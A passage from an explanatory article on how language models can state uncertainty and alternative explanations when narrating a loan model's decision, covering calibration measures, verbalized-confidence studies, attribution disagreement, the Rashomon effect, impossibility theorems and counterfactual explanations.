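where x_j is the patient's value for feature j, the same symbol with a hat is the rebuilt value, and ω_j is the feature's share of the total attribution. Features that matter more to the prediction thus count for more, and each term in the sum gives one feature's contribution to the doubt.

In one of their cases, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty of 0.916. The feature "smoker: yes" contributed 0.48 of that. An oncologist who saw these numbers commented that it was not enough to know whether the man smokes; one must also know how much. A narrator with the same breakdown in its prompt could produce an equally useful comment.

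More elaborate measures are not always better, though. On the lung cancer data, the new measure correlated with the model's prediction error at 0.69. Comparing several separately trained models, much like the five loan versions, gave a correlation of only 0.18, which varied widely between runs. But entropy, which requires only the model's predicted probabilities, reached 0.68, and on the colorectal cancer data it beat the new measure (0.70 against 0.60). A bank should check which measure predicts its own model's errors before a narrator reports it to customers.

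### Asking for a stated confidence

It costs much less to ask the language model how sure it is:

> After the letter, list each claim you made about why the bank refused the loan. Next to each, give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the data above support it.

This prompt covers only the language model's uncertainty about its own text. It can't reveal anything about the bank's model, which the language model has had no access to. If a user asked how reliable the refusal is without supplying measurements, any percentage in the reply would be a guess.

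One reply doesn't show whether its percentages mean anything, either. For that, researchers collect many stated confidences and compare them with how often the statements were right. In a calibrated set, nine out of ten statements made with 90% confidence are correct. The usual summary of the gap is the expected calibration error. It sorts the statements into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

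$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of statements, n_b is the number in group b, and the two barred terms are the average stated confidence in group b and the share of its statements that were right.

Suppose a narrator makes 100 claims. It states 50 of them with 90% confidence, and 35 of these (70%) are right. It states the other 50 with 60% confidence, and 30 of these (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Each group contains half the claims, so the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.10.

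Stated confidences can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If the narrator had made all 100 claims with 65% confidence, the error would be zero, since 65 of them were right, but a reader couldn't tell which claims to doubt. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right claim has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant 65% scores 0.50, the same as guessing. The narrator with two levels of confidence scores only 0.55, because it made many of its wrong claims with 90% confidence.

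The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model can improve its score either by being right more often or by stating more accurate probabilities.

### How well language models judge their own answers

Models did poorly in early tests of stated confidence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) asked five models for an answer and a confidence on eight sets of questions, from arithmetic to law. Most of the confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, a pattern also found in how people express confidence. The average calibration error ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and even GPT-4's average AUROC was 0.627. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on school mathematics problems, its calibration error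 was only 0.064, but this was because it claimed 100% confidence every time and was right 93.6% of the time.

They also compared five wordings of the request, and none was best in every case. On GPT-4, the most dependable approach was to show the model its answer in a new conversation and ask how likely the answer was to be correct. This fits the idea that a model that has just produced an answer is already committed to it.

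Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had more success asking for several guesses. When they gave GPT-3.5 science exam questions and asked for one answer with a probability, its calibration error was 0.234. When they asked for its four best guesses with a probability for each, the error fell to 0.065. GPT-4's error fell from 0.201 to 0.056. They took the idea from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they consider other answers first.

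The four guesses mainly lowered confidence overall. They did little to separate good answers from bad. A measure of GPT-3.5's accuracy on the questions where it was most confident rose only from 0.744 to 0.763. On questions designed around common misconceptions, the calibration error was still 0.203 with four guesses. A narrator faces a similar danger when the data contradict an expected reason that sounds right.

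More recent models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

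| Respondent | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| One human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

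Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence and was right more often when it stated higher confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated confidence either near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers, with little relation to whether they were right. The human result comes from one volunteer who had a minute per question and access to the internet, so it is only a rough reference point. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023 because the questions are different.

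According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt only asks for a percentage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that reasoning models' stated confidences are so concentrated that reinforcement learning has few other values to try out and reward.

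Some of the missing information may exist inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's activations contain well-calibrated information about whether its answer is right, but that its stated confidence varies along an almost unrelated direction. Adjusting the activations so that the stated confidence matched the internal estimate lowered the calibration error more than prompts ranging from cautious to confident did. Users of a commercial chatbot can't make this adjustment.

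### Doubt in words

Most readers of an explanation will see words such as "probably", not percentages. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether such words match how consistent a model is. They split a response into separate claims. For each claim, one language model scores how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1, and the model under test answers the same question 20 more times. The share of these answers that support the claim serves as the model's internal confidence in it, with unclear cases counting as half. The score for a response R with N claims is

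$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

where dec is the decisiveness of claim A_n and conf is the internal confidence. Suppose a letter states flatly that debt was the main reason (decisiveness 1.0) and 16 of 20 further letters agree (0.8). It adds that the new job "may have counted" (0.5), and 12 of 20 agree (0.6). The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the score is 0.85.

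Liu and colleagues call a high score faithful, meaning that the model's wording matches the consistency of its answers. A model can score 1 and still be wrong, for example if it makes the same mistake 20 times and states it bluntly. Across 16 models and 10 data sets, they found that models mostly failed to match their wording to their confidence, and a general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Their own prompts, which tell a model to reflect on how sure it is and then choose its words accordingly, raised the score by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the results to those of a simple request in 83% of comparisons.

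*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also found that most models hedge unreliably, but that a carefully designed prompt can make their hedges competitively calibrated. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports substantial gains from fine-tuning models to hedge according to how consistent their own answers are. Anyone who can't retrain a model should at least give it a more detailed instruction than "mention any uncertainty".

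### Sampling several explanations

Instead of asking a language model how sure it is, one can ask the same question several times and count how often it agrees with itself. Each request needs a new conversation, and the sampling temperature has to be above zero, or the replies will be nearly identical. A prompt for the loan case could be:

> Using the data above, name the one factor that did most to cause the refusal, and give your reason in one sentence.

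If four of five replies name the debt and one names the job, the agreement on debt is 0.8. Xiong and colleagues write this as

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

where M is the number of samples and the indicator is 1 if sample i gives the same answer as the original and 0 otherwise. On school mathematics, agreement among five samples separated GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones far better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.927 against 0.548. The advantage was smaller on questions of professional law (0.656 against 0.522). Wrong calculations tend to go wrong in different ways, while a mistaken belief about the law is likely to come up every time.

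A list of guesses in one reply is not a substitute for separate replies. Prabhudesai and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions about cars and deliveries, and compared 25 guesses listed in a single reply with 25 separate replies. The single-reply lists looked much alike whether the question was clear, ambiguous or about a car that did not exist. Separate replies to an ambiguous question, such as one about a car's cargo space that didn't specify whether the seats were up or folded, tended to cluster around more than one answer. They gave few examples, and GPT-3.5 is an old model.

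Low agreement can also mean that the prompt lacks information. In *Prompting the Unknown*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2026) use a theoretical model to prove that responses vary less when the prompt contains more task-relevant information, and their experiments support this. If the loan narrator keeps naming different top factors, the designer should first check what the prompt leaves out.

Agreement among samples can't reveal an error that the language model makes every time. GPT-4o mini almost always reversed the effect of work experience in the employee data, so five samples of one such narrative would probably have agreed on the wrong direction. Agreement among the narrator's samples also doesn't show whether the five versions of the bank's model agree with each other.

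### Confidence in the explanation

The studies above mostly test whether a model's confidence matches the accuracy of its answers. It is harder to establish whether the reasons in an explanation are right. A chatbot can diagnose pneumonia with justified confidence and still give reasons that played no part in the diagnosis.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) tested this with three OpenAI models on mathematics and common-sense questions. The models either rated how important each word of the question was for their answer or wrote out their reasoning step by step. Their stated confidence in these explanations averaged 94.46%. In one printed example, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the model has to work out how many Steven has. Its explanation, given with 100% confidence, assigns 60% of the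 importance to the word "peaches" and none to the numbers.

The prompt may have inflated these figures by asking for the "final answer and overall confidence" on one line. A note explains that the confidence refers to the explanation, but a model could easily have reported its confidence in the answer instead. A prompt should ask for confidence in each claim of the explanation, separately from the answer.

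Tanneru and colleagues also measured agreement between explanations. They asked each question in ten paraphrased forms or sampled five explanations of the original question, then checked how many of the three most important words kept the same rank. For step-by-step reasoning, they checked whether each step had an equivalent in the other explanation. Strict ranking can exaggerate disagreement. For example, two loan explanations that list the job and the repayment term in opposite orders would agree on only one of three ranks, even though the two factors have the same Shapley value.

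Where explanations agreed more, they also tended to be more faithful to the model's behaviour. For the reasoning steps, this held on four of five data sets. But the comparison uses averages for whole data sets, so it is weak evidence that a single explanation can be trusted because it was stable. Tanneru and colleagues also report that explanations were more stable for correct answers than for wrong ones, although none of the ten tests on GPT-3.5 and only four of the ten on the older InstructGPT were statistically significant.

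Calibration is harder to define for explanations because there is often no known correct explanation to compare them with. A reader can check the loan narrator's claim about the direction of a feature against the SHAP table, but no such table exists for the chatbot's claim that a cough led it to pneumonia. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (2025) proposes a method that attaches a statistical guarantee to an explanation after the model has written it, including for noisy medical questions. Such a guarantee still depends on what its designers count as a correct explanation.

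### Asking when the explanation would fail

A different request asks for no level of confidence at all:

> List up to three facts that, if true, would make the explanation above wrong or misleading. For each, name the data that would show whether it is true. If the data above give no reason for concern, write "none found".

In the loan example, a good reply would be that the explanation is misleading if the new job counts heavily only when the repayment term is long, and that scores for changed applications would settle this. The narrator can raise this possibility without knowing whether it is true. The oncologist's comment about the smoker was similar, and the hospital learned from it which fact to collect.

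Readers can't tell from the answer which of the listed conditions holds. Without the instruction to name the data, the model may also give standard disclaimers that would apply to any applicant. There is little direct evidence for this request. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest prompts that tell a model to look for potential problems, but they did not test any. The nearest result comes from the judges in the energy experiments, where DeepSeek-R1 caught far more of the altered forecasts than GPT-4o did under the same instruction to check the inputs. The usefulness of the request therefore depends on how well the language model can notice a problem.

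### Invented percentages and constant hedging

A sceptic could object that all these prompts only change the style of the explanation, because a model will make up a percentage if it has to give one and will express doubt in every case if it has to express doubt. The clustering of figures at round numbers above 80% supports the first complaint. But that complaint is too sweeping for self-explanations, because the stated confidences of models such as Claude Opus 4.6 do contain information about their answers. It is much stronger for a narrator, whose knowledge of itself does not help it judge another model.

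Supplying measured values in the prompt largely solves this problem, since narrators reliably copy them. A narrator can still attach a supplied number to the wrong claim, as GPT-4o did with its error margin, so the prompt has to specify what each number refers to.

They don't solve the problem of constant hedging. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, simulated predictions from an uncertain model and had nine language models put them into words. Each prediction was a list of 100 probabilities of an event, such as a flood. The language model chose one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood and one of seven for the prediction's certainty. A score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the phrases followed the order of the numbers, with a penalty for phrases that a model never used.

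GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but 0.37 on uncertainty, and none of the nine models scored above 0.40 on uncertainty. All nine used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of how tightly the 100 numbers clustered. Adding the exact most likely value and a measure of concentration to the prompt improved no model's score. GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time it saw the same input, so repeated sampling would not have revealed the problem.

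The test probably overstates the failure. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues rescored the answers by the actual spread of the numbers, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. None of the simulated predictions was very uncertain. Their standard deviations, calculated from the published settings, ran from about 0.007 to 0.07, compared with about 0.11 for the five loan scores. A model was therefore arguably right never to choose "completely uncertain", though its words should have changed more over a tenfold difference in spread. The researchers add that some caution may be appropriate when the subject is cancer or floods.

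One way around this is to let software decide when the narrator should hedge. The software can compare the five scores with the limit and add an instruction to the prompt only if the versions disagree, for example to state that one of the five would have approved the loan. Someone still has to decide how much disagreement deserves a warning, and the rule covers only the doubts its designer thought of.

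The same approach can work for a self-explanation, because agreement between samples can also be measured. If a chatbot diagnoses pneumonia in 14 of 20 separate runs, the software can put that count into the prompt for the explanation. The doctor then reads "14 of 20 runs" instead of an invented 90%, though the chatbot could have made the same mistake in all 14 runs.

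## Alternative explanations: what counts as one, and how to ask for it

An alternative explanation of the loan refusal is a different account of why the model scored this applicant at 0.72, one that the available evidence does not rule out. A prompt that asks only for "other explanations" does not specify what they should explain. People use "alternative" to mean at least four things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

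| Alternatives | Loan example | What could decide between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two attribution methods that disagree | SHAP ranks the debt first, and another method ranks it last | Often nothing, because the methods answer different questions |
| Equally accurate models that reach the same output differently | One model relies on the new job, another on the long repayment term | Data on applicants who have only one of the two |
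| Two readings of one attribution | The job and the term count separately, or mostly in combination | The model's scores for changed applications |
| Arguments for and against the output | The applicant will fail to repay, or will repay | What happens to the loan |

Readers can also take an attribution as a claim about the world. They can read the new job's Shapley value of 0.15 as meaning that this model adds risk for a new job, or that people in new jobs really are worse at repaying, but only the first follows from the value. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns business researchers against the second reading, because many models can fit the same data and an explanation of one model reflects only one possible account of how the data arose.

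Arguments for and against the output concern whether it is correct, not what caused it. Suppose the applicant's new employer has guaranteed the job for five years. That is a good reason to think the refusal was a mistake, but it can't explain the score of 0.72 because the model has no input for guarantees. Conversely, a model might correctly detect disease in an X-ray because of a watermark on the image, an example from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). Every argument for the diagnosis would then be sound, but none would mention the watermark that caused the output.

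A dual explanation argues both for and against an output's correctness. Suh and colleagues propose something similar, in which a language model gives a doctor a set of other possible diagnoses, each with its own explanation. These diagnoses are alternatives to the output rather than alternative explanations of it. Doctors may well need other diagnoses more, but a prompt should specify which of the two the model should give.

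### Two correct attributions for one loan

One of the simplest attribution methods removes a single feature, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. For the loan applicant it gives a different ranking from SHAP:

| Feature | Score without it | Fall in score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt (A) | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| New job (B) | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Long repayment term (C) | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
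| Sum | | 0.70 | 0.50 |

SHAP ranks the debt first and removal ranks it last because of the joint term, 0.20BC, which disappears if either the job or the repayment term changes. Removal adds the full 0.20 to both features' values, so its three values add up to 0.70, which is 0.20 more than the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline. SHAP's values must add up to exactly that gap, so it splits the joint term and gives each of the two features 0.10.

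Both results are correct. Removal measures how much the score would fall if one factor were absent and the others stayed. SHAP divides the gap among the factors so that their shares add up to the whole gap. A third method could start from the baseline applicant and add each factor alone, which gives 0.20 for the debt and 0.05 each for the job and the term. Without the joint term, all three methods would give 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05.

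Anyone who can run the model can measure the joint effect directly. The applicant scores 0.72 with both factors, 0.47 without the job, 0.47 without the long term and 0.42 without either:

$$0.72 - 0.47 - 0.47 + 0.42 = 0.20$$

If the two factors worked separately, the result would be zero. A narrator given this one extra number could report the combined effect as a measured fact. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods for text that likewise score pairs of words, because scores for single words can't capture an effect that depends on two words together.

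### How often attribution methods disagree

The loan model is small enough to show where the disagreement comes from, which is usually much harder to tell with real models. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with attribution methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. By disagreement, the data scientists meant different top features, a different order or opposite directions of influence. Nearly all thought the numbers themselves were not comparable between methods.

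The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. One of them, pairwise rank agreement, is the share of feature pairs that two attributions put in the same order. The loan case has three pairs. SHAP and removal both tie the job with the term, but they disagree about how the debt ranks against each of them, so the agreement is 1/3. They agree on direction, because all three features raise the risk under both methods. A narrator could therefore safely state the directions here but should be careful about saying which factor was "most important".

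Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, possibly because it has 20 features instead of seven. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. But some pairs agreed consistently, and on images LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. The researchers used enough samples for each method's results to settle, so random noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

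These measurements come from particular data sets and models, so they don't prove that methods must disagree. They also don't show which method was right in any given case, and practitioners had no reliable way to decide. In a second study, 25 participants chose between conflicting explanations. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about which explanation matched their intuition. A narrator choosing between two attributions could easily choose on similar grounds, since language models already tend to distort attributions to fit prior expectations.

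*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train a model. That may be worthwhile for a new model, but it changes the model, so it can't explain a refusal that an existing model has already given.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose that everyone in the bank's records who had a new job also asked for a long repayment term, and nobody else did. B and C are then always equal, and the following three formulas give every past applicant exactly the same score:

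$$\begin{aligned}
\text{risk} &= 0.22 + 0.20A + 0.05B + 0.05C + 0.20BC\\
\text{risk} &= 0.22 + 0.20A + 0.30B\\
\text{risk} &= 0.22 + 0.20A + 0.30C
\end{aligned}$$

All three formulas give the applicant a score of 0.72, which leads to a refusal. Under the second formula, the new job has a Shapley value of 0.30 and the repayment term has a value of zero. Under the third, these values are swapped. The bank's records can't be used to choose between the formulas, but a new applicant with high debt, a new job and a short repayment term would score 0.47 under the first, 0.72 under the second and 0.42 under the third.

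The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four accounts of the same murder are all reasonable. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, define the Rashomon set as all models of a given class that perform about as well as the best one:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{M : L(M) \le L(M^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

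Here L is a model's error, M* is the best model and ε is the extra error allowed. The size of the set depends on ε and on the class of models considered. Rudin and colleagues attribute the effect partly to noise, because when outcomes such as loan defaults are partly random, the data can't single out one model.

They show it on real credit data with 23 features. Seven types of model were between 69.7% and 73.8% accurate. The researchers scrambled one feature at a time and recorded how much each model's error grew:

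| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving credit burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The most important feature for logistic regression made no difference to the additive model. These figures describe the models' behaviour over the whole data set, so they don't show that the explanations for a single applicant would differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models on single predictions. It reports that when both models made the same prediction, the rank correlation between their attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of pairs.

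How much this matters depends on what the applicant wants to know. The question "Why did the bank refuse me?" is about the one model the bank used, so the other models are not alternative explanations of what it did. They become relevant if the applicant asks whether a new job is really a sign of risk, or whether next year's model will give the same reason. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. A narrator can therefore be right that the job counted against the applicant but still mislead if it adds that new jobs make people default.

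*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) studies a feature's importance across a class of good models rather than in just one. For the three loan formulas, the new job's Shapley value ranges from 0 to 0.30. A narrator given that range in the prompt could write that the bank's current model counts the job against the applicant, but that other models would fit the bank's records equally well without using the job.

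### What the impossibility results rule out

Two mathematical results are sometimes cited as proof that attribution doesn't work. Both prove something narrower, and their assumptions matter for the loan case.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider someone who uses an attribution to predict how a model behaves near an input, for example whether more debt would raise the risk score. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that have two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and if a model is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own effect.

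Suppose a model scores risk from debt alone. The applicant owes $20,000 and scores 0.70, and the baseline applicant owes nothing and scores 0.20. The debt's attribution must then be 0.50, whatever the model does at other amounts of debt. The risk score could still be rising at $20,000, or it could have peaked at $15,000 and started to fall. The attribution is the same in both cases, so the applicant can't learn from it whether owing slightly less would lower the score or raise it.

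The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user tests one claim about the model against another using only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, both taken for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves this, with 0.5 for each. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, that the baseline includes cases outside the range in question, and that the class of models is flexible enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions, which is usually true of neural networks but not of linear models. The loan model's yes-or-no features don't meet the first assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although the Shapley values don't show its joint term for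 a similar reason.

To check whether the worst case is rare in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on real tables and images. They found that SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. On simple tables, LIME and methods based on the model's local slope could do better. They recommend deciding which question matters, then running the model many times to answer it.

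Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether a ranking of features can match the model's own attributions, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order. The second and third loan formulas show why it can't do all three. A ranking that orders every pair has to put either the job or the repayment term first, so if it stays the same for both formulas, it contradicts one of them.

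The proof assumes only that the class of models contains two that rank the same features in opposite orders. This is likely when features are strongly correlated. Caraker and colleagues consider a feature's overall importance across a data set, but the argument applies equally to its importance for one applicant. The result does not constrain a bank that explains only its current model and accepts that the ranking may change with the next one.

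They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, and that retraining can reverse the order of two features up to half the time. The rate of one half applies to interchangeable features, and few real pairs are exactly interchangeable. These figures come from a preprint by independent researchers and deserve more caution than the proof, which is only a few lines long. The researchers propose averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when the data can't separate two features. In the loan letter, a tie would read "your new job and long repayment term, which our records can't tell apart".

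### Four ways to ask

Suh and colleagues suggest a prompt that presents several interpretations and encourages users to compare them. In their example, LIME names one feature as most important, SHAP names another, and the language model lists possible reasons for the difference. They did not test it. A version for the loan could be:

> Two methods gave different results for this refusal. Shapley values, which divide the gap between the baseline score of 0.22 and the applicant's score of 0.72, are 0.20 for debt, 0.15 for the new job and 0.15 for the long repayment term. Removing one factor at a time lowers the score by 0.20 for debt, 0.25 for the new job and 0.25 for the long repayment term. Explain why the results differ. Do not call either method wrong unless the data show an error.

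The designer has to run two methods on the same input and define both. This is worth doing because the two lists together contain information that the Shapley values alone do not. The falls add up to more than the gap, so they must include some effect more than once. The debt has the same value in both lists, which suggests that the shared effect involves the job and the repayment term. A capable narrator could infer this from the two lists, but could not infer it from only the names of the two top features.

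Another approach is to ask for hypotheses that a test could separate:

> Give up to three different explanations of why the model produced this score. For each, predict the score if the applicant's job were no longer new. Then name one further test whose result would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

If the job and the repayment term counted separately, at 0.15 each, the model's score would be 0.57. Its actual score is 0.47, which rules out this explanation. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) describes a system built on a related idea. The system uses separate prompts to write explanations, make predictions from them and reflect on the results, and it collects and combines several good explanations.

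The usefulness of this request depends on the tests that follow it. Unless someone runs the model, the reader gets only a list of guesses. Running the bank's model can't distinguish between the three formulas that fit the bank's records equally well, because that requires repayment data on people with a new job and a short term. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that models can agree in one region of inputs and diverge in another, so the most useful tests use inputs for which the explanations predict different results.

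The cheapest request needs no new data:

> Here is an explanation of the refusal. Using only the data above, make the strongest case that it misdescribes why the model produced this score. Do not discuss whether the refusal was right.

The last sentence keeps the reply focused on what caused the score. Without it, a language model may well argue that the applicant deserves the loan, which is easier to write and sounds more helpful. The critic can only find faults that are detectable from the data, such as a reversed direction or an unsupported claim. The critic should probably work in a new conversation, since GPT-4 judged its own answers most reliably that way in tests by Xiong and colleagues.

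A designer can also have a second language model argue the opposing case, since it has no earlier explanation of its own to stay consistent with. Both models need the same data, and someone has to compare their arguments. The second model should preferably come from another developer. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 14B, from the same developer, both described the failing students' strengths as weaknesses, so either would have been a poor critic of the other.

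Suh and colleagues also suggest telling the language model that it is a "helpful XAI adversary" (XAI is explainable AI) and raising the sampling temperature to get more varied explanations. Both changes may produce more alternatives, but they don't add evidence about which one is true.

### What language models report about their own features

When the explained model is a language model, it can be asked which features mattered, but its reply may not be a reliable attribution. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared such replies with measured SHAP values. Four small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, predicted company bankruptcies, loan repayments and whether finance workers in Hong Kong would keep their licences.

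The researchers ran SHAP on 250 cases from each data set. They recorded a feature's influence as positive if its SHAP values tended to rise with the feature, negative if they tended to fall, and neutral if the correlation was between -0.1 and 0.1. Separately, they gave each model one feature name at a time and asked whether the feature's impact would be positive, neutral or negative, with or without a brief reason. Random guessing would match the SHAP result 33% of the time.

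| Model | Match with SHAP, no reason requested | Match with SHAP, reason requested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Two of the four were close to chance or below it. AlMarri and colleagues describe the gain from asking for a reason as consistent, which is true of the averages, but the match got worse in four of the 12 combinations of model and data set. Each percentage is also based on only 12 to 20 features per data set.

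The models also made mistakes about their most important features. The researchers suspect the models answered from associations with the features' names, and suggest replacing names such as "profit" with neutral labels to reduce this.

The study is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it seems. The models were asked what impact a feature would have "on the classification task", which they could reasonably take as a question about companies or borrowers in general rather than about how they had used the feature in a particular case. They were also poor predictors, so some of their measured SHAP directions may reflect erratic behaviour that no description would fit. The larger models that Mayne and colleagues tested gave explanations that did help to predict their behaviour. Still, a language model's own explanation is best treated as one more hypothesis to test, particularly if the model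 is small.

### False balance, invented alternatives and anchoring

A list of alternatives can make them look equally well supported when they aren't. After the test that gave 0.47, a letter that says the job and the repayment term "may count separately or in combination" is misleading, because the evidence has ruled out that they count separately. The prompt can require the narrator to drop accounts the data contradict, rank the rest by the evidence for them, and name that evidence. It shouldn't ask for a percentage for each account, because the narrator would have to make it up.

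But ranking can go wrong in the opposite direction. If the bank's records can't separate the job from the repayment term as a cause of default, a prompt that demands a ranking will get an arbitrary one, so the instruction should allow ties.

The second objection is that a language model asked for three alternatives will produce three, whether or not they exist. Narrators have already invented reasons to justify a decision about students that their data didn't seem to support, and a quota of alternatives creates similar pressure. The prompts above therefore ask for "up to" three. A designer can go further:

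> Include an alternative only if you can point to data above that support it or leave it open. If there is no credible alternative, write "no credible alternative found" and name the data that rule out the most obvious one.

With this permission, a narrator that tends to produce a single coherent story may answer "none found" every time. Requiring it to name the data makes that harder, and makes a false "none found" easier to spot. For example, the Shapley values alone can't rule out a combined effect of the job and the repayment term, so if the narrator claims they do, a reader can identify the mistake.

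The third problem is anchoring, the tendency to judge later accounts by the first one. A language model that has just written that debt was the main reason may produce alternatives that are variations on debt. Designers can ask for the hypotheses before the model writes any explanation, or collect each one in a separate conversation. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became less overconfident when they had to give several guesses, which suggests that requesting the alternatives together helps. However, they tested answers to exam questions, not explanations.

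Readers can also anchor on whichever account comes first. If the evidence clearly favours one account, putting it first does little harm. Otherwise, the letter can open with what all the accounts share, for example that the debt, the new job and the long repayment term each raised the score, and then say what remains open.

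## Counterfactual flips, found by search or reported by the model itself

The alternative explanations of the refusal don't tell the applicant what would have to change for the bank to approve the loan. Someone can find that out by running the bank's model on changed applications, without choosing between SHAP and removal. When a language model explains its own answer, a user can also ask it which change would have altered that answer, but the reply still needs testing.

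### The nearest input with a different output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions to people by describing what would have changed the outcome. For example, a bank could tell an applicant who earns £30,000 a year that it refused their loan but would have offered them one if they earned £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depends on outside facts and leaves out the model's inner workings. People can use it without understanding the model's weights, of which there are 941 even in the small neural network in one of the paper's examples.

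Many changed inputs could reverse a decision, so they define the ideal counterfactual as the one that alters the input as little as possible. Their software looks for it by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here f is the explained model, x is the original input, x' is the changed input, y' is the output the person wants, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises an x' that misses the wanted output, and the second penalises an x' that is far from x. The weight λ sets the balance between them. When λ is small, the best solution leaves the input almost unchanged. The software raises λ in steps until the best x' gives an output close enough to y'.

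The loan model is small enough to check by hand. Three yes-or-no features allow seven changes to the refused application:

| Change to the application | Facts changed | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high debt | 1 | 0.52 | Refused |
| Job no longer new | 1 | 0.47 | Approved |
| Shorter repayment term | 1 | 0.47 | Approved |
| No high debt, job no longer new | 2 | 0.27 | Approved |
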